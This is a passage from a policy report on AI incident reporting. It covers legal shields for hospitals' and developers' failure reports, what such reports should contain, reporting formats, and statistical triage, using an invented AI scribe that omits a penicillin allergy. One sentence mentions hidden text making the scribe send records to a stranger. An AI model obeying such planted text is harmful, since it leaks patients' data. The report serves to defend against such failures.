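The privilege covers the report and the analysis, but not the original records. The man's lawyer can still get his medical notes, which include the blank allergy line, and can question the doctor who signed them. The Act also excludes information that exists separately from the reporting system, and courts have disagreed about how much this exclusion covers. In 2014 Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold information that state rules required it to put in an incident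 report. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result for records that state law required. Florida's constitution also gives patients a right to see reports of harmful incidents.

These rulings matter to lawmakers who want both a duty to report AI failures and a privilege for the reports. If a state orders hospitals to keep a log of AI errors, the 2005 Act may not protect the log, and a hospital that had reported freely under the privilege might become more cautious.

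The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient-safety organisation. Almost all of these hospitals considered it valuable, but uncertainty about the legal protections had slowed the programme. These figures are more encouraging than those for mandatory device reports, though hospitals that choose to join may already take safety more seriously than others.

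For the AI scribe, the main difficulty is sharing a protected report with the vendor or the model developer. Federal rules let a hospital share protected reports about an FDA-regulated product with the FDA or with a company that must report to it. Most scribes aren't regulated as medical devices, so the hospital usually can't rely on that permission. It could remove everything that identifies the hospital, staff and patient, but this may leave out what the developer needs to find the fault. It could also write a separate report without the privilege, which could then be used against it in a lawsuit.

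### Immunity from penalties: pilots and NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

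A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of who wrote the report. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can show the strip and avoid a fine or suspension.

TinyFish, a technology company, says the main conditions for protection are that the pilot reported the violation within 10 days and that it was inadvertent. The scheme doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, and an injured passenger can still sue.

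A 1982 case shows how courts can interpret "inadvertent". The captain of a Western Airlines jet landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming, reported it to NASA and asked to keep his licence, but a federal appeals court upheld his suspension. The court said that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the very edge of a table has made a choice, even if they never meant to spill it. It considered the captain more like the second person because he had not checked his charts properly.

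NASA has received more than two million reports. That is strong evidence that pilots will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and get something in return, but it doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented.

The bargain would help a hospital less than it helps pilots. The FAA polices pilots closely, so they benefit from its promise not to punish them, but no regulator is likely to fine the hospital in the worked example for a blank allergy line. The hospital's loss comes from a private lawsuit, which a scheme like NASA's would not affect. Developers would gain more from such a scheme because California and the EU can fine them.

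TinyFish compares NASA's system with SAFE, an AI alliance that plans to collect incident reports from companies. SAFE's reports go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent recipient, and companies that disclose have no formal protection. SAFE listed removing names as a design principle but had not yet put it into practice. An AI scheme could copy NASA's independence without a new law by choosing a recipient that neither regulates the reporter nor competes with it.

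### Civil and antitrust immunity: the 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to protecting a company that warns another. It covers *cyber threat indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a malicious website. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

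Several other protections come with this immunity.

- Companies can exchange indicators and help each other respond without breaking antitrust law.
- Giving an indicator to the federal government doesn't waive any existing privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Public-records laws don't apply to it.
- Regulators can't use it to punish lawful activity, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

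Under the U.S. Code, all contracts and terms-of-service agreements remain in force, so a company that has promised to keep something secret must do so. Competitors still can't use a security exchange to discuss prices, customer lists or future plans. The Act also doesn't require anyone to share a warning or act on one. A similar law for AI would protect the hospital when it reported the missing allergy, but it wouldn't require the developer to act on the report.

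The Act doesn't currently cover a report that the scribe omits penicillin, because nobody attacked the scribe. A report of hidden text that makes the scribe send records to a stranger would probably count as reporting a security weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence.

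#### Two lapses and a deadline in December

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signed a renewal until 30 September 2026, backdated to the first expiry |
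| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 |

After Congress first revived the Act, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised clients to prepare for another lapse, which came within three months. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the backdated renewal, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the latest extension. As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire within days.

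The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress to adopt the House's text. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). His complaint is about the federal cybersecurity agency's past conduct and has little to do with whether companies should be able to warn each other.

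If the Act expires, it still protects sharing that took place before then. That clause is worth copying, because a hospital deciding whether to report needs to know that its report will still be protected if a patient sues two years later.

#### Did the shield increase sharing?

The evidence on whether legal protection increases reporting is mixed. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* says that companies had no readily available way to share cyber threat information before the Act, and that the Act led to automated tools for doing so. The main one is a federal system that passes indicators between computers. The legal protection was the same in 2020 and 2024, but the number of participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*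 (2025).

The number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but one company that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of those in the collection open to all participants. In 2022, the total had fallen sharply because a single federal agency stopped contributing. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views. The ten who replied found the system useful, but they may not represent the rest.

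Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that the first lapse had raised the legal risk of sharing, particularly between private companies. Yet Paubox reported that the security chief of Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations exchange threat information, said the lapse barely affected its members' sharing. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and members already knew and trusted each other. A permanent expiry might have a larger effect, as the Congressional Research Service expects. Still, neither the figures nor the lapse suggests that immunity by itself makes companies share.

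### How much protection the hospital's report has

The table applies these laws to a report about the missing penicillin allergy, assuming the hospital is in the United States.

| Where the hospital sends the report | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, which forwards it to the developer | Whatever the contracts promise | A patient's lawyer can usually demand it from the hospital, the vendor or the developer |
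| A patient-safety organisation | Privilege and confidentiality | The medical notes and recordings; the developer may never see the report |
| The vendor, under the medical-device rule | No use in private lawsuits | Near misses, minor injuries and any scribe that isn't a medical device |
| A cybersecurity exchange | None, because the fault isn't a cyber threat | Everything |

A direct report to the vendor and developer would do the most good, but it has the least legal protection. Contracts can add a little. The vendor and developer can agree that a report made in good faith isn't an admission of fault, that they won't sue the hospital or end its contract for sending one, and that they will keep it confidential. They can also drop any clause that stops the hospital from warning other customers. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, not an injured patient, and a court can order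 the companies to produce the report even if they agreed to keep it confidential.

### Proposals for AI

In September 2026 GovAI recommended trials of safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. Its brief is about the developers of the most advanced models, as is *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the think tank IAPS. IAPS suggests a law to shield developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests a bond that each developer pays in advance and gets back gradually as it participates in good faith. Unlike immunity alone, the bond gives companies a reason to send useful reports.

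Other proposals would build a reporting channel first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) calls for a federal hub that would accept voluntary reports of serious AI risks and harms. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing. The distinction also matters for legal protection. The 2015 cyber law suits quick technical warnings between companies, but an account of how a patient was harmed raises questions about compensation that a malicious web address does not.

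The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would do much more than protect reports. It would protect a developer from some lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use its AI product, provided the developer publishes technical information about the model and updates it within 30 days of discovering a significant new kind of failure. A developer that acted recklessly would lose this protection. The bill does not appear to have advanced, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. Requiring updates about new failures is a good idea because it ties the developer's protection to telling its customers. But the bill limits liability for the harm itself, so the man with hives might be unable to sue the developer at all.

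None of these proposals focuses on deployers. A state could run a fairly simple trial for them by protecting AI failure reports from half of its hospitals for two years, then comparing how many usable reports each half sent to vendors and how many led to a correction. Given the weak results for medical devices and cyber threats, it would be sensible to run such a trial before enacting permanent protection.

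### What a shield could hide

A person injured by a product often can't find out why without suing. A family's lawsuit exposed the redesign of GM's ignition switch. If a reporting law had kept GM's engineering files out of that lawsuit, the recall might have come even later. Patients harmed by an AI scribe would be in a worse position, because they can't inspect the model and may not know that the hospital used it.

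Secrecy can also hurt careful companies. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company in an industry for harm caused by the least responsible one. A confidential scheme could help prevent this by publishing incident counts and rates but not the reports, as long as it also collects data on how much the AI systems are used, which is needed to calculate the rates.

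Broad immunity could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can spend $3 million on extra tests to avoid a 10% chance of paying $50 million in damages. The tests would save it $5 million in damages on average, more than they cost. If an early report would halve the damages, the tests would save only $2.5 million, and a developer interested only in money would skip them and plan to report promptly.

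The objection is much weaker against a law that protects only the report. The developer would still owe the full $50 million if the patient proved the case with other evidence. Even this narrow protection might be enough to make reporting worthwhile for the hospital. If it cut the added chance of liability in the worked example from 1% to 0.3%, the expected cost of reporting would fall from $11,000 to $4,000, which is less than the expected gain of $5,000.

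#### Protecting the report but not the facts

Congress included a rule of this type in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs can't obtain or use a company's mandatory report to the government, or documents created solely to prepare it. The company's logs, emails and other records stay open to discovery, so it can't hide an existing document by attaching it to a report.

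An AI version would also need to treat the consultation and note attached to a report as ordinary records, and require whoever holds them to preserve them. If the vendor deletes its copy of the prompt and output after 30 days and the developer never kept one, the hospital's report may contain the only evidence of what the model did. GovAI separately recommends specifying what data developers must keep, and a safe harbour would make that more urgent.

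The hospital should also have to tell the patient what happened. Otherwise, the patient could get the facts but wouldn't know to ask for them.

#### Ending the protection if nobody acts

A shield could also expire if, within perhaps 90 days, the developer had not corrected the fault, warned its other customers or explained in writing why it thought no correction was needed. Plaintiffs could then use the report to show that the developer had known about the danger. This would close the gap in the cyber law, which lets a company that ignores a warning keep its immunity.

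Only the developer should lose its protection in that case. The hospital can't make the developer fix a model, so it would have little reason to rely on protection that ended when the developer was slow. The hospital should stay protected for the report, but not for carelessness afterwards. If it kept using the scribe for months without checking allergy lines, later patients should be able to sue over that.

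A developer could claim to have met a deadline by making a quick change that fixes the reported example but not the underlying fault. An independent reviewer would have to check the correction, at least for failures that could kill people.

#### Excluding reckless conduct

Most people would agree that a company shouldn't escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it, but the reporter has to predict whether a court will call its conduct reckless. The Western Airlines captain presumably thought he had made an honest mistake. If the vendor had two weeks' notice of the new model and tested it on only 100 consultations, a jury might call that reasonable, careless or reckless, and the vendor's lawyer could not guarantee which.

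Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by listing the conduct that forfeits protection. The list might include knowingly filing a false report, hiding an earlier injury, or continuing to sell the product after confirming that it could kill. It would miss some bad conduct, but a hospital or vendor could tell from it whether it was protected. The exclusion would also do less harm if it removed only the immunity from penalties and kept the report privileged, since even a reckless company's report may help another hospital's patients.

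## What a failure report should contain

If a hospital reports only that its AI scribe "left out an allergy", the developer of the underlying model can do almost nothing. Its engineers have to reproduce the failure, judge how dangerous it is, look for similar cases and work out how often it happens. No single organisation has all the information they need, so the hospital and the scribe's vendor have to write the report together.

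### What the engineers need

To reproduce the failure, the engineers have to run the same version of the model on the same transcript, with the same system prompt and settings. One common setting, the *temperature*, controls how much the output varies from run to run. Another limits the length of the answer, and a tight limit could by itself keep the allergy line out of the answer. If the model can use tools, such as a search of the patient's record, the engineers also need to know what each tool could read or change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) describes AI behaviour as "tightly bound to deployment context, data, and model components". If the report omits one of these details, the failure may not appear in the developer's tests.

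The report should include the output and a sentence on what it should have been. For example, an engineer who didn't hear a consultation can't tell that a tidy note about it left something out.

To judge severity, the engineers need to know what harm occurred, what harm could have followed and how somebody noticed the error. In this case the pharmacist happened to ask about penicillin, whereas a routine check would probably protect the next patient too. A near miss caught by luck therefore deserves almost the same priority as an injury.

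The vendor should also describe the failure in general terms, such as "the model leaves out facts that a speaker mentions in passing", because similar cases may differ in their details. A search for "missing allergy" won't find the insurer's lost claim or the law firm's lost deadline.

The engineers also need the numbers of failures and consultations over the same period. NHTSA learned more from individual cases than from totals, but individual cases don't show how many consultations went well.

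### Version identifiers

A version identifier has to be more specific than a product or model family name, because a company may release several versions under one name, much as GM sold two different ignition switches under one part number.

Each time the model writes a note, the vendor's software should save the version that answered, which may differ from the version it requested. If the host later moves the account to a new version at the same address, the vendor may have no other way to find out which version wrote the note.

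Even the right model version may not be enough to trace a failure. Anthropic's faults in 2025 were in the infrastructure that ran its models, so the same version could work properly on one machine and badly on another. If the host gives each call a request number, the vendor should also save it so that the host can trace the machine. The vendor also needs release numbers for its own prompt and settings, because it can change them without the host or the developer knowing.

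Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging all of this along with the inputs and outputs, in a form that makes unauthorised changes detectable. If a host won't disclose the version, the vendor can run the same 20 test consultations every night. A sudden change in the notes would suggest that the host has changed something since the previous night.

### A completed report

The table shows an invented report about the missing penicillin allergy. The hospital files its part on 16 October, and the vendor adds the technical details when it forwards the report to the developer. Everything marked "first filing" is required, but "unknown" is an acceptable answer. This keeps a report with a missing date from getting lost the way some of Honda's claims did.

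| Field | Entry | Who supplies it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The hospital's medication-safety pharmacist | Hospital, first filing |
| Product | AI scribe, outpatient clinics | Hospital, first filing |
| Time and record | 5 October 2026, 14:20; note 88213 | Hospital, first filing |
| What happened | The patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, but the allergy line was blank | Hospital, first filing |
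| What should have happened | "Penicillin: rash" on the allergy line | Hospital, first filing |
| Actual harm | None to this patient; a man in another department got penicillin on 15 October and broke out in hives, possibly from the same fault | Hospital, first filing |
| Possible harm | A fatal allergic reaction | Hospital, first filing |
| Detection | 14 October, by a ward pharmacist who happened to ask | Hospital, first filing |
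| Action so far | Doctors check every allergy line | Hospital, first filing |
| Model version | General-5, version of 21 September; before 5 October, version of 11 May | Vendor, on forwarding |
| Host and request number | Host's eastern US region; request 7f3a-0926 | Vendor, on forwarding |
| System prompt | Release 3.8, unchanged since August; includes "Record only what matters for today's visit" | Vendor, on forwarding |
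| Settings | Temperature 0.2; maximum 900 words | Vendor, on forwarding |
| Tools and permissions | None; the model can't open the patient's record | Vendor, on forwarding |
| Input | Transcript with identifying details changed; the speech software had heard "penicillin" correctly | Vendor, on forwarding |
| Output | The complete note, with the same changes | Vendor, on forwarding |
| Original records | Vendor keeps them for two years and will show them on request | Vendor, on forwarding |
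| Repeat runs | Allergy missing in 7 of 20 runs on the new version and 0 of 20 on the old | Vendor, follow-up |
| Failures and exposure | 10 allergies missing from 2,000 notes after the change, and 1 from 2,000 before it | Vendor, follow-up |
| General description | The model leaves out facts that a speaker mentions in passing | Vendor, follow-up |

The hospital's part of the report needs no technical knowledge, and a pharmacist could probably fill it in within ten minutes. The vendor can look up most of the rest from the recorded time and note number.

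The last few rows contain the strongest evidence. By 16 October the hospital knew of two cases in about 2,400 consultations, or one in 1,200. The vendor's search found 10 in 2,000, or one in 200, so the hospital had probably noticed only about a sixth of its failures.

Eleven of the 4,000 notes the vendor searched were missing an allergy. If the change of model had made no difference, each of the 11 would have been equally likely to come from before or after it. The chance of at least 10 coming after it would then be 12 in 2,048, or about 0.6%. Something almost certainly changed around 5 October, but these numbers alone can't show that it was the model. The repeat runs are better evidence that the model was the cause, because the vendor kept the transcript, prompt and settings the same and changed only the model version.

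The vendor should also say which consultations its failure rate is a percentage of. If patients mentioned an allergy in 250 of the hospital's 2,000 later consultations and the model left it out in 10, the failure rate is 4% of the consultations where an allergy came up, but 0.5% of all consultations. At an allergy clinic where half the patients mention one, the same model would leave out an allergy in 2% of all consultations. A developer that compared only the overall rates might look for a nonexistent fault in the clinic's setup.

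### Which agent and which model acted

Some products link several *agents*, programs in which a model decides what to do next and can use tools to do it. Suppose the scribe's next release has four agents that run on models from three developers.

| Step | Agent | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcriber | Developer A's speech model | Transcript includes the penicillin allergy |
| 2 | Summariser | Developer B's general model | Summary leaves it out |
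| 3 | Note writer | Developer C's general model | Note has a blank allergy line |
| 4 | Filing agent, with permission to change the patient's record | Developer B's general model | Blank line replaces an older "penicillin" entry |

The allergy first disappears at step 2, so the vendor should report the failure to developer B. To check whether the note writer is also at fault, the vendor can give it a correct summary several times and see whether the allergy appears in the notes. The filing agent did the most lasting damage because it erased a correct entry that another doctor might have relied on. The vendor can prevent that immediately by removing the agent's permission to delete allergies, whatever developer B does about its model.

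To reconstruct these steps, the vendor needs one number for the whole consultation, which every company's software passes on to the next. For each step, the log should record

- the agent, and the version of the model that answered;
- which earlier step started it;
- what it read and what it produced;
- which tools it used, and with what permissions.

A record of what an agent read matters most when agents share a memory. A wrong entry saved by one agent can mislead another days later, even if neither called the other. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing agent memory systems may not keep good enough records for an investigation.

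The vendor's own logs should show who provided an AI system and who deployed it, but outsiders have a harder time identifying who was responsible. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models independently identify the companies behind AI incidents from public records, then measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Across three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for who had provided a system but only 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed it.

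### Existing formats

Most of the new formats for AI incident reports descend from one framework, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, wrote for the OECD. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is reporting;
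- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

A report can therefore meet the OECD's minimum without naming the product or the model inside it. That is understandable, because the framework is meant to help policymakers compare harms across countries. Perset and colleagues also allow others to make more of the criteria mandatory.

The European standards body ETSI turned the OECD's framework into a data format in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) requires eight fields: the OECD's seven plus a version number. Unfortunately, this number identifies the version of ETSI's format, not of the AI product. The specification also contains errors. Its printed code lacks several commas, so software can't read it without corrections. Its list of severity levels contains "incident" twice and omits the OECD's "disaster", and its list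 of AI tasks omits "content generation", the task a scribe performs.

A companion document, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), describes a directory for finding incident databases and other resources. The directory could help a hospital find a database, but it doesn't send the hospital's report to anyone.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is also in preparation. The working draft has 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* by Garris, the project's editor. The draft includes near misses, whereas an earlier proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, covered only incidents that had occurred. The draft doesn't cover who should report or to whom, so even the finished standard may not help a report reach a developer.

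In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a list of components for mandatory reports. It covers the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the technical data include *model cards*, documents in which developers describe their models, so a report that followed the list would probably identify the upstream model. But CSET calls its list "intentionally high level", and the list doesn't cover how to deliver reports. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate what reporters can't know at first.

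Sidhu and colleagues propose the template that best documents the model. The reporter fills in a separate block for each AI system involved, must give the model's name and version, and marks whether that system was the main contributor. The template doesn't require a description of what the system did, which looks like an oversight.

The table compares the formats that list individual fields with FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system from 2026.

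| What the developer needs | FLARE-AI | OECD | ETSI | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes, as part of identifying the system | Optional | Optional | Required for each model |
| Name of the model's developer | Software can infer it from the model | Optional, in the same field as the deployer | Optional, in the same field as the deployer | No field |
| System prompt | No separate field | No field | No field | No field |
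| Steps to reproduce | Optional | Optional | Optional | No field |
| Several linked systems | Reporter can list several | Optional tick box and explanation | Optional tick box and explanation | Separate block for each |
| Amount of use | How common the flaw is, but not total use | Breadth of deployment, such as "pilot project" | Breadth of deployment | Number of people affected |
| Delivery to the developer | Yes | No | No | No |

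None of these formats has a field for the number of consultations, so a developer couldn't calculate a failure rate from the standard fields. They also have no separate field for the system prompt, which is almost as serious a problem for companies that build on someone else's model. A vendor could put both in an attachment, but the developer's software would then have trouble comparing them across reports.

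### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is the only one of these formats that both identifies the model and can send the report to its developer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed it after finding five main problems in a survey of 12 reporting schemes run or proposed by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases.

- Reporters have trouble finding the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's.
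- Schemes accept different kinds of problem and classify them differently. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bug bounty covers only three.
- Forms collect inconsistent information and often omit details that recipients need.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. The researchers found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw.
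- Few schemes explain what to do with material that is illegal even to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, where the failure occurred and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

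FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. The answers determine which other questions appear. Only six of the 30 possible fields are required. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. When the reporter selects a model, the software suggests the model's developer as a recipient.

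This works well for a researcher who knows which model failed. The hospital probably doesn't, and if it selects "unknown", the software can't use the model to identify the developer. The vendor would have to complete the report first. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through a supply chain of models, which they leave to future work, so FLARE-AI doesn't yet solve the hospital's problem. Their sample report also gives the version only as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name that OpenAI used for several successive versions.

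Testing has so far improved the form but hasn't shown that it increases reporting. In mid-2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of them a hospital, and security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and having nowhere to explain an uploaded file, and the team fixed these problems. Several organisations had promised to connect their systems, but the team gives no figures for use and leaves the effect on reporting rates to later studies.

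### How much to require

Longpre and colleagues found that people who file reports generally want fewer questions, while those who receive them want more detail. Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer reports people file when the form is longer. The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by sending a short report first, as long as the vendor's software fills in the version, settings and request number automatically.

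Sidhu and colleagues recommend the same approach. In their template, the reporter marks a report as initial, follow-up or final, and each date as known, estimated or unknown. The follow-up may never come, so the first report should name who will supply the missing details and when they are due. Otherwise, the developer may wait for weeks without knowing whom to ask.

The wording of a form can also discourage people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) observes that companies wary of recording harm still collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes. A developer might receive more reports if it called its form a bug report, though the label wouldn't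 protect the hospital in court.

### Categories or free text

Fixed categories make reports easy to count and route, but a bad set of categories can hide a fault, as NHTSA's broad headings did with GM's ignition switch. Categories also become outdated: Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most recent incidents under "other".

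There is less reason to make reporters choose categories now that software can assign them afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify AI incidents, and it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 (kappa = 0.92). Those records often came with news articles, so a hurried note from a hospital ward would probably be harder to classify. Still, a developer that had kept the original wording could reclassify years of old reports whenever it discovered a new kind of fault.

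The hospital should therefore describe what happened in its own words and choose from a fixed list only for severity and type of harm, which determine how quickly someone reads the report. It shouldn't have to choose a cause, because a wrong guess, such as "microphone", might send the report to the wrong team. Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to describe only the system's observable behaviour at first, but later require them to list suspected causes, with "unknown" as an option. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that reporters could tell whether training data or a system prompt had caused a flaw.

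### Full logs, privacy and trade secrets

Dixon and Frase recommend a standard set of information for all AI incident reports, adjusted for each field's privacy rules. A full log from the scribe is the best evidence of what the model did, but it contains a patient's medical history and the vendor's prompt, which a competitor might want to copy. The vendor can redact the log, send a hash of it, or let the developer see the original on request.

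*Redaction* means removing or replacing sensitive details. The vendor should replace the patient's name with another name, because a black bar or a row of Xs could change how the model responds. The vendor should then run the redacted transcript 20 times. If the allergy is still missing from about seven of the outputs, the redacted version is good enough to send. If it is never missing, one of the details the vendor removed or replaced probably helped cause the failure.

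Redaction doesn't guarantee privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. A patient with a rare disease in a small town may be recognisable from her story alone.

The vendor can shorten its prompt in a similar way, by deleting one line at a time until the failure stops. Suppose it stops when the vendor deletes "Record only what matters for today's visit". The vendor can send the developer that one line, keep the rest secret, and fix its product the same day by rewriting the line. The developer would still want to know about the failure, because the older version of the model followed the same instruction without dropping allergies.

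A *hash* is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even a comma produces a different one. If the vendor sends a hash of its prompt with every report, the developer can tell, without reading the prompt, that 40 failures involved the same one. If the vendor later discloses the prompt, the developer can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the one the vendor used at the time.

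However, engineers can't reproduce a failure from a hash, and a plain hash doesn't protect a patient's name well. Anyone with a list of the hospital's patients could hash every name and look for a match. The hospital could prevent this by hashing the names with a secret key that only it holds.

For the most serious failures, the vendor can keep the original log and let a named engineer from the developer read it on the vendor's system, which records each time the log is opened. This protects privacy better than emailing the file, but it is slower. It also works only if the log still exists, so the vendor should stop automatic deletion as soon as the hospital's report arrives, without waiting for a decision on whether the developer will need the log.

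## From reports to a fix that reaches every deployer

Once the vendor forwards the hospital's report of the missing penicillin allergy, the model developer has to fix the model and get the fix to everyone who uses it, including the insurer and the law firm. The table shows how the developer handles the report at each step.

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Receive | Acknowledges the report, names an engineer and asks the vendor to keep its logs |
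| Remove duplicates | Groups it with the insurer's lost claim and the law firm's lost deadline |
| Rank | Puts it near the top, because an allergic reaction can kill |
| Reproduce | Runs the transcript 20 times on the old version and 20 times on the new one |
| Find the cause | Changes one thing at a time: model version, host, settings, prompt |
| Choose a remedy | Returns vendors to the old version, then corrects the new one |
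| Warn other deployers | Tells every vendor that uses the new version |
| Confirm the result | Tells the vendor and the hospital what it changed, and asks them to check |

These steps can overlap. With a failure this dangerous, the developer should warn vendors as soon as its engineers have reproduced it, even if they don't yet know the cause.

Grouping similar reports matters more for AI models than for ordinary software. A software bug report often includes a stack trace, a record of what the program was doing when it failed, so one report may be enough to find the faulty code. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, point out that AI models provide no such trace, and that developers need several examples to show that a failure is systematic. They built a tool that places similar reports close together on a map.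 In a test, ten AI practitioners used it to find consistent failures in a model that detects glasses in photographs, even though the model was more than 99% accurate. Retraining on more examples of those failures improved the model, but results from a small image classifier are only a rough guide to repairing a large language model.

Some carmakers use software to label each complaint or repair record with the hazard it suggests. NHTSA recommends running several of these classifiers, so that a defect has more than one chance of being spotted early. An AI developer could do the same, as long as it keeps count of the reports under each label and records which vendor sent them. It needs this information to judge whether a failure has become more common.

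### How many reports are too many

Even a model that hasn't changed will attract some complaints. Let r be the usual rate of reports about missing facts, and N the exposure, measured here in sessions. The developer should expect λ = r × N reports. If the reports are independent of each other, a formula called the Poisson distribution gives the chance of receiving at least k of them:

P(k or more) = 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup> × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ<sup>k−1</sup>/(k−1)!)

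Suppose customers usually send 2 reports per million sessions, and the new version has run for 3 million sessions. The developer should expect 6 reports. The last column of the table shows what happens if customers become twice as willing to report, so that they would send 12 even if the model had not changed.

| Reports received | Chance if the developer expects 6 | Chance if it should expect 12 |
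|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 55% | 98% |
| 10 or more | 8% | 76% |
| 12 or more | 2% | 54% |
| 15 or more | 0.14% | 23% |

If the expected number really were 6, the developer would get 15 or more reports only 0.14% of the time, so it should investigate. That doesn't mean there is only a 0.14% chance that the model is fine. A developer that checks 1,000 kinds of failure every month will get one or two results this extreme each month, on average, by luck alone. NHTSA's own tests lacked this baseline for how many extreme results to expect by chance.

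If the developer just added a report button to its website, or a newspaper just wrote about AI scribes and allergies, customers may report failures that they would have ignored a month earlier. Fifteen reports might then not mean that the failure rate has risen. Missing a real increase is more dangerous. If the failure rate doubles but half of the customers who used to report have given up, the developer still receives about 6 reports and sees no change.

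The developer can partly correct for the effect of news coverage on reporting by comparing the new version with the old one during the same week, since customers on both will have seen the same news. It can also check whether reports of unrelated failures have risen by the same proportion. Neither check is perfect. For example, a story about allergies may prompt more reports of missing allergies without affecting reports of other failures, so the second check would miss its effect.

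The formula also fails if the reports aren't independent. If one pharmacist sent 10 of the 15, the developer has learned mostly about that pharmacist's hospital. The developer also shouldn't wait for a statistical result when a single report describes a potentially fatal failure that its engineers can reproduce.

### Pooling reports across deployers

If 20 vendors split the 3 million sessions equally, each handles 150,000 and should expect 0.3 reports. If 15 of them receive one report each, none has much reason to worry, because a vendor would receive at least one by chance about 26% of the time. But the developer can add the reports together and see that it has 15 when it expected 6.

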